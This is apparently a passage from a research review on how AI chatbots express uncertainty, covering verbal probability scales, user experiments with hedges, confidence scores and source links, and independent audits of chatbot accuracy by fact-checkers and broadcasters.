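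Most of the literature supports the view that each reader has a stable meaning for each probability word, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Some studies contest this because the meaning can change with the context. For example, Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought "possible" meant a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. A likely explanation is that speakers often soften bad news, and listeners correct for it. A user who makes the same correction for a chatbot may overestimate the risk of a serious side effect.

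In *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, Kejriwal (2026) reports that language models often use words such as "maybe" and "probably" differently from people.

### Fixed vocabularies

Some organizations have tried to solve this problem by giving each expression of likelihood an official range of probabilities. The idea has a long history in US intelligence. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the analyst Sherman Kent recalls an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. The analysts had to decide how likely an attack was and then find words that would give the reader "our exact judgment".

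The current American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

| US intelligence | Range | IPCC | Range |
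|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The American ranges meet only at their edges, while most of the IPCC's overlap. A 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" on the IPCC's scale, but it falls outside the American range for "likely". A 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report.

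Both organizations also use the word "confidence" to describe how well supported a judgment is, rather than how probable an event is. IPCC authors choose one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how much it agrees. An American analyst's confidence reflects the quality of the sources and the reasoning, so an analyst could say with high confidence that a coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

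A "high confidence" label on a chatbot's answer is ambiguous even to experts. A machine learning researcher would probably take it to mean that the answer is likely to be correct, while a climate scientist would probably take it as a statement about the evidence. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought confidence meant agreement among sources, which is close to how the IPCC uses the term.

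Trained authors have trouble with the distinction too. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that the IPCC applied its scales inconsistently in its fifth major report and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

### Whether readers use the official ranges

A fixed vocabulary helps only readers who know the ranges and apply them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%, though its official meaning was more than 90%.

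Some volunteers could open the official table at any time, but this made little difference. They also gave a lowest and a highest value for each word. Excluding "more likely than not", only 13.5% of these ranges lay fully within the official one, compared with 6.1% for volunteers who never saw the table. Other volunteers saw the official range printed beside each word, and their best estimates fell outside it 41% of the time, compared with 53% for those without numbers in the text.

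The wording of the sentences may have made the task harder. To get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers had reworded several sentences, and three then contained double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been" warming. But the volunteers gave similar answers for different sentences with the same term, and later studies found the same problem. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues report that people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges beside the words helped in that study too.

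Outside the laboratory, many readers never look at the table that gives the range for each word. According to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), participants in an earlier online survey by Budescu's group clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues tested four formats on 924 people, using statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could open a table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw only the words.

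The score was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, divided by the full span of the two. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span, for a score of 53%. Average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% with words alone, and only the brackets brought a substantial improvement.

In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) object that readers lose points under this score for interpreting a term more precisely than the official range does. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is within the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin reanalyzed the data using the share of the reader's range that falls within the official one, which is 100% for this reader. Average agreement rose in every condition, and brackets still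 did best by a wide margin, with 82% agreement compared with 60% for either the table or the hover text and 51% for words alone.

These results are a good reason to print numbers beside words, but the test was easy. Readers who saw "55–80%" only had to repeat it when asked what the authors meant, and even then their answers did not fully match the official range. None of these studies tested whether the numbers led to better decisions.

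Budescu (2016) proposed the change to the IPCC, with the option of a narrower range where the evidence allows, such as "Likely (65%-75%)". His example of a default range for "likely" was 60–85%, the same as the range of the middle 80% of answers in Kucharski's quiz. Readers have less to learn when the defined ranges start from what they already take the words to mean.

Some readers are uncomfortable with numbers, and a figure can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Ulmer and colleagues add that people generally treat round numbers as approximate, so readers may take "65%" as a rough guess but "67%" as a measurement.

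If a chatbot added a range to every "probably", the model would also need to use the word consistently, and Liu and Cohan's tests suggest that models do not. A developer would do better to start from a calibrated number and choose the word to match. The user would still need to know what the number refers to. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining this on screen, along with how the system calculated the number.

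## Controlled experiments on how confidence signals change users' decisions

Surveys can show how people interpret "85%" or "probably". To learn how such signals affect people's responses to actual answers, researchers run experiments that show people answers with different signals and compare what they believe or decide. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, started with ordinary explanations that had no added signal, to find out how much readers can tell from the text alone.

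### What readers can tell from an explanation

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answer and explain multiple-choice exam questions, and had GPT-4o mini do the same for trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. They did not see the token probabilities, which the researchers used to measure the model's confidence. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model gives its answer a 46% chance of being correct, while a reader who finds the explanation convincing gives it 95%.

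The usual scores work for both sets of numbers. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error (ECE) and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROC values, so it measures how much worse readers are than the model's token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the 122 people who saw ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was large:

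| Model and questions | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, readers | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. Their calibration error was much larger than the model's in all three cases. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong. Readers who thought they knew a topic well were not noticeably better at judging the model's answers on it.

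The choice of questions probably made readers look worse calibrated than they would be in ordinary use. To cover every level of model confidence, the researchers included many questions on which the three models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so a reader who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would be overconfident.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations rewritten to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations were long, short, or reduced to the opening statement alone. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Participants put more trust in explanations with more confident wording and in longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long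 explanations and 0.57 with the opening statement alone.

The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. Among these responses, both gaps were smaller than with ordinary explanations for all three models. This is a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence, but report that the exact values had little effect on the result.

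On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording helped them recognize when the model's answer was doubtful, but it did not make their own choices more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. They had only their own knowledge to draw on when they doubted the model, and few of them were experts.

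### First-person and impersonal hedges

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In a September 2023 experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot. The researchers chose the answers so that four were right and four were wrong.

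One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. The other two saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
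|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. The two hedged groups also did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is only suggestive. One possible reason for a difference is that, in their comments, participants who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to limits of the AI system (21% versus 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

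The group without AI had the highest accuracy. Half the AI's answers were wrong, and people often accepted the wrong ones. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw unhedged answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance.

### Less trust or better-placed trust

A warning can reduce overreliance by making people trust every answer less. Suppose users accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If a warning lowers both figures to 60%, users trust the chatbot less but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They are better at it if a signal lowers their acceptance of wrong answers to 40% and leaves their acceptance of right answers at 80%.

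Kim and colleagues give the figures needed to look for this difference, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It shows how often people answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right and whether its answer had a hedge:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
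| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 8.4 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of questions, the average effect of a randomly placed hedge is

8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.0 × *a*

With impersonal hedges the two numbers are 15.2 and 11.7. The results depend heavily on how good the AI is:

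| Share of AI answers that are right | Effect of a first-person hedge | Effect of an impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
| 80% | −0.7 points | −6.3 points |
| 90% | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |

This calculation is rough, because people might react differently to hedges from a system they knew to be more accurate. But it shows why the experiment's main result may not apply to a chatbot that is usually right. Extra doubt is useful when half of all answers are wrong, even if the hedges are poorly matched to the errors, but when nine in ten answers are right, the hedges need to appear mostly on the wrong ones.

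Some of the first-person group's advantage also came from answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, this group was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing a few hedges seems to have made them more careful with the system as a whole. They also reported less desire to use it, which could be a drawback if people already trust a system too little.

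### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

A hedge at the start of an answer does not show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about the uncertainty helps. Their 192 participants, nearly all with a university degree, answered eight medical questions. They saw answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were right, and could open links in those answers or search Google within the page.

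Each participant saw one of four displays. The first had no confidence signal. The second showed a single uncertainty score for the whole answer as a bar. The third was a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth shaded words in darker red the lower their token probabilities were, and let users set the uncertainty level at which shading began.

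| Display | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the small differences in that column could be due to chance. The single score made people less sure of their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI.

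Highlighting words made users more likely to agree with the AI, even though it was meant to point out doubt. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Half the answers were wrong, so the gain from accepting more right answers and the loss from accepting more wrong ones cancelled out. (A table in the paper gives a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%.) Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the highlighting gave "local reassurance". If only a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look as if it has been checked. Token probabilities are a poor basis for that reassurance because they mainly reflect wording.

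The diagram, by contrast, reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no signal, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers attribute this to people using the diagram as a substitute for it. The diagram showed arguments for and against the claim with a score on each, which may have felt like enough.

With the diagram, people searched the web on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong. The second figure matches the average for people without a signal, so the drop in searches was mostly for correct answers, which did not need checking. Accuracy still did not improve, and one likely reason is that checking often failed. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them got only half right.

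This experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail because each display also used a different graphic, and the word-level scores came from a different source than the scores in the other two displays. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncalibrated to resemble what current systems might show, so a better signal might have different effects. With 48 people per group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest change in accuracy.

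### Choosing what to check in a long answer

Users often have to decide where to start checking a page of text that may contain several errors, a problem that yes-or-no questions leave out. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface for this, *U-Lens*, which marks particular claims in a long answer, and sometimes relations between claims that may not fit together, and ranks them by how much they need attention. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example with a web search or a follow-up question.

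Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, each worked on two long answers, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler interface that marked every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to imagine that they could check only five items before passing the text on to a teammate. Both interfaces took their scores from the same calibrated signal, but U-Lens used a different method to find relations between claims.

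With U-Lens, participants spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on items that turned out to contain no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished sooner, in 22 minutes instead of 29, and wrote better notes for the teammate. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. (An average of 1.75 is possible with 16 people but not with 18, so the paper may have left two participants out of some of its figures.)

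The explanations seem to have helped people find a specific question to ask. One participant said of the sentence labels, "what exactly are you questioning?" Participants chose the recommended way of checking in only 43 of 90 cases, so they were not simply following the system. But several worried that they had stopped reading the rest of the text, and one said they would never have checked a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. The main measures cover the items people checked and provide little evidence about errors they missed elsewhere, so a user with U-Lens could make five excellent checks and still pass on a serious mistake.

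As with the medical displays, the study changed several features at once. It compared a full set of guidance with a plain label, so it does not show whether the ranking, the finer marking or the explanations made the difference.

### First impressions and the effect of learning the truth

In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues asked 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly to rate a chatbot from a single screenshot. The screenshot showed the chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, and the wrong starting dose was five times the right one.

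The screenshot had one of five indicators or none:

- A small text label below the answer read high or low confidence.
- A chat bubble gave the same information more prominently.
- A percentage was either 85% or 30%.
- Icons stood for the sources, with no statement of confidence.
- Source icons came with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check.

At first the indicators had small effects. People trusted answers with a text label about 0.13 standard deviations more than answers with a percentage, and answers with source icons about 0.16 more. Many of the differences from the version without an indicator were not significant. People also rated answers marked as high-confidence slightly more accurate than those marked as low-confidence, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

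Being right raised an answer's perceived accuracy about as much as being marked "high" confidence did. Among the answers with a confidence indicator, people rated right ones 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The two effects added together, so a wrong answer with high confidence would have seemed about as accurate as a right answer with low confidence. The indicators did little to change people's minds, but people's own judgment gave them little protection against wrong answers.

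The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while a right answer raised trust by 1.9 standard deviations compared with a wrong one. This is expected, because a label that estimates the chance of an answer being right adds nothing once people know whether it is. Chatbot users usually have to decide before they know, so the small effects found before participants were told are more relevant to their decisions than the lack of a detectable effect afterward.

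The second rating better shows what happens after a misleading signal. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the chatbot had expressed high confidence and by 0.41 when it had expressed low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident error is especially damaging and that cautious indicators may be safer. But trust may have fallen more after high confidence partly because it started higher.

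They also suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions. People rated the medical answers as less accurate whatever the indicator, but the tests that compared high and low confidence found no significant difference between topics in how much the confidence level mattered.

Participants in this experiment saw only one example, could not open the sources or use the chatbot again, and did not have to act on an answer. The results therefore describe first impressions. People might pay more attention to an indicator when a decision depends on it.

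### What sources do to reliance

Unlike a confidence score, a link to a source gives users a way to find the right answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* showed that people report reading sources more than they do. In the groups with AI, participants said they had relied on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as relying on the source.

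*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which has the same lead author, tested the effects of sources and explanations separately. In August 2024, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions about surprising facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a right or wrong answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

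| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Given only an answer, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already thought. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong, so people trusted it more without getting better at judging its answers. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71% without an explanation to 28% with one.

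Sources made people more likely to agree with Theta when it was right and less likely to when it was wrong. People also spent more time on questions with sources, especially when Theta was wrong (1.39 minutes with sources, 0.89 without). Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the sources contradicted it. Yet when Theta gave sources without an explanation, people opened at least one source on only about 28% of questions.

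Chatbots usually give an explanation along with any links, and that combination was less effective. People still accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when Theta gave neither. When Theta was wrong, adding sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though most of those final answers were wrong.

A much larger experiment seems to point the other way. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults, AI-generated search results on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding references raised people's trust and their willingness to share the result with a friend. It made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken, irrelevant or invented.

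These results are broadly compatible. Theta's links led to real pages, most of which contained accurate information, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of catching an error. An invented link can only make an answer seem more credible. The two experiments also measured different things. Li and Aral asked people how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy a result was, while the Theta experiment recorded whether people accepted answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Some of Theta's users also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which fits the larger experiment and suggests that sources can also reassure people who don't open them.

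### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement about other signals also comes from differences in the outcomes that studies measure. Li and Aral also tested highlighting passages in orange where the model's confidence was low and in green where it was high. The highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share, and they conclude that it did so whether the displayed confidence was high or low. But no group saw only green, so the experiment did not test a display of high confidence by itself. Lower average trust also does not show whether people became better at rejecting false statements, and it could be harmful if most of the highlighted text was accurate.

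*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson that Warren and colleagues describe, measured how often people accepted wrong answers separately from how often they rejected right ones. Highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Measuring only one of these effects would have given a misleading picture of whether the highlighting helped.

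*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk warnings for people who ask chatbots about health and measured how sure participants felt about when to rely on a chatbot. The paper acknowledges that this does not show whether they would rely on one at the right times.

Other disagreements probably come from differences in the participants and the task. The medical experiments of 2024 and 2026 were similar in design, but only the earlier one found a gain in accuracy. Without a signal, participants accepted about 67% of the wrong answers in the earlier experiment and about half in the later one, so the later signals had less overreliance to reduce. Villavicencio and colleagues think that public awareness of AI errors has grown, and many of their participants said they checked answers because they knew chatbots make mistakes. The signals also differed. A phrase like "I'm not sure" at the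 start of an answer is hard to miss and easy to understand, whereas some users of the later displays complained that they did not know how the system calculated its scores.

The number of examples each person sees also matters. Changes in wording had strong effects in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which each person saw many answers and could compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure". In the screenshot experiment, each person saw only one indicator, so the small effects may understate what users would learn from seeing high and low marks every day.

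Finally, the signals differed in how well they predicted whether an answer was correct. Kim and colleagues assigned hedges to answers at random, and the screenshot experiment paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers. Such designs isolate how people react to a signal, but users cannot learn to rely on a signal that carries no information. The results look better where signals have been more informative. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a music recommender, by Radensky and colleagues, in which accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance. In a study of programmers, highlighting the code most likely to need editing helped them finish faster.

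## Independent checks of chatbots in public use

The participants in these experiments judged answers that researchers had selected, often so that half were wrong. Fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups ask chatbots ordinary questions and grade the answers they get. The British charity Full Fact published a recent example, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026 as the first report in a year-long series.

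### The same questions every day

Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, an article on a business news site, the test covered five models. The fact-checkers compared the answers with their own benchmark answers and used five criteria:

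- Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency means that the answer communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limits and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness means that the information is current, or that the chatbot recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency means that the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question has a different wording.
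- Civic responsibility means that answers on democratic questions are balanced and do not amplify misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK without noting that some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They also attributed claims to sources unevenly. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

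Repeating the test daily matters because a single result can mislead. If a chatbot had a 90% chance of answering each of the 22 questions correctly, it would get between 18 and 21 right on most days and all 22 about one day in ten, even if the chatbot itself never changed.

Each chatbot gave 1,540 answers over ten weeks, but to only 22 questions, repeated daily. The report is therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but weaker evidence of how common they are across everything people ask.

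Timeliness and consistency can also conflict. If a benefit rate rises in the sixth week, a good chatbot changes its answer that week, even though this makes its answers less consistent. Graders therefore need a correct answer for each date. Most laboratory tests use a fixed answer key, so they cannot measure how quickly a chatbot updates its answers when the facts change.

### Before and after a fact check

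In a different trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters took claims they were about to fact-check, wrote a neutral question about each one, and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. They asked again after publishing each fact-check. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real.

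Many of the 39 listed errors involve more than one model. Counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers, 26 of them from Grok. Neither number is an error rate, because Full Fact does not give the total number of answers. The questions were also harder than most because they concerned false claims that were spreading at the time.

The second round of questions showed how much an answer can depend on what other people have published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once the fact check was online. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its answer then included the false claim that he was not the mayor. Chatbot answers about a breaking story are probably least reliable in the hours before anyone has checked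 it, when many people are asking about it.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had accessed their models through an API, which is meant for software developers, rather than through the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest.

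The point about the API is fair, since an app may run a different model with different instructions and search tools. The retest is weaker evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact checks were already online and the questions had become easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's newest generation at the time, gave nine of the 67 wrong answers.

### Questions about the news

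The BBC carried out an influential earlier check in December 2024. It asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC sources where possible. The BBC usually blocks these companies from reading its site but lifted the block for the test. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in about nine out of ten. Eight quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from those articles.

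Forty-five journalists graded the answers on accuracy, sources, impartiality, context and three other qualities. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, they counted even a small mistake as significant if it might mislead a reader. The Decoder suggests adding independent graders and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much worse these answers were than a human summary.

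The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 common questions to the free versions of the same four chatbots in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

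For each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor errors that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could. Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

| | Any significant issue | Sources | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
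| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst total but the fewest significant factual errors. Its total mostly reflects problems with sources, which include giving no direct source at all. Someone who wants to check an answer has good reason to care about that, but it does not mean that three in four of Gemini's answers were false. Without Gemini, the headline figure of 45% would be 34%. (The accuracy column leaves out misquotations. With those included, all four chatbots fall between 18% and 22%.)

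Outdated information was one of the most common factual problems, as it was in Full Fact's tests. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. All four chatbots tested could search the web, so access to current sources did not prevent the error.

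The EBU and BBC also compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds. The share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), which suggests real improvement. The comparison is rough, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second. The broadcasters also had to agree on the second set of questions earlier, so it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

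When the EBU published the results in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites the 2025 figures. The products have changed since they were tested, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash.

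### Public services and elections

An outdated answer about a benefit or a voting deadline can do more harm than one about the pope. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit organization, tested models on questions that people might ask about government services, such as how to apply for the welfare payment Universal Credit. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), the ODI generated about 22,000 questions and answers from the government's website, gov.uk, and compared the models' answers with the official information.

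The models, which included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, were generally accurate. But their accuracy varied greatly between questions, and every model gave some badly wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In a case of prompt ambiguity, Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking for its legal form, which determines the deadline.

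Claude 4.5 Haiku tended to surround the relevant facts with unrelated information, but when the researchers made models answer more briefly, accuracy fell. The ODI attributes the drop to statements that gov.uk did not support. Some of those statements may have been true but come from other sources, so the real drop in accuracy may be smaller than the measured one.

This test is closer to a laboratory benchmark than Full Fact's daily questions are. Every question was based on an official page that answers it, whereas real users sometimes ask about things no page covers or start from a mistaken assumption. The ODI's published examples of serious errors also come from open models, not from the best-known chatbots.

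Still, it found the same confusion between the UK's nations. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. In the BBC's 2024 test, ChatGPT and Perplexity described a rise in the energy price cap as UK-wide, though it did not apply in Northern Ireland, as the BBC articles they cited made clear. Three organizations found this error over almost two years, using different questions and models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one test. Because the answer is correct for most of the population, someone in England might never notice the problem.

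Voting rules in the United States also vary by locality. The Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products on voters' questions before the November 2026 midterm elections, on behalf of the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in the October data were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

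Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### Refusals, disclaimers and tone

Few of these wrong answers would have reached users if the chatbots had declined to answer when they lacked good information, but chatbots now rarely decline. In the 2025 broadcasters' study, they refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), counting extra questions on local topics, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU and BBC also cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots asked about false claims in the news gave no answer 31% of the time in August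 2024 and 0% a year later.

NewsGuard believes this change led to more false information, because chatbots that had gained web search stopped declining questions. That is plausible for questions built around false claims. But on the BBC's ordinary news questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell while refusals also fell, from 13 to one.

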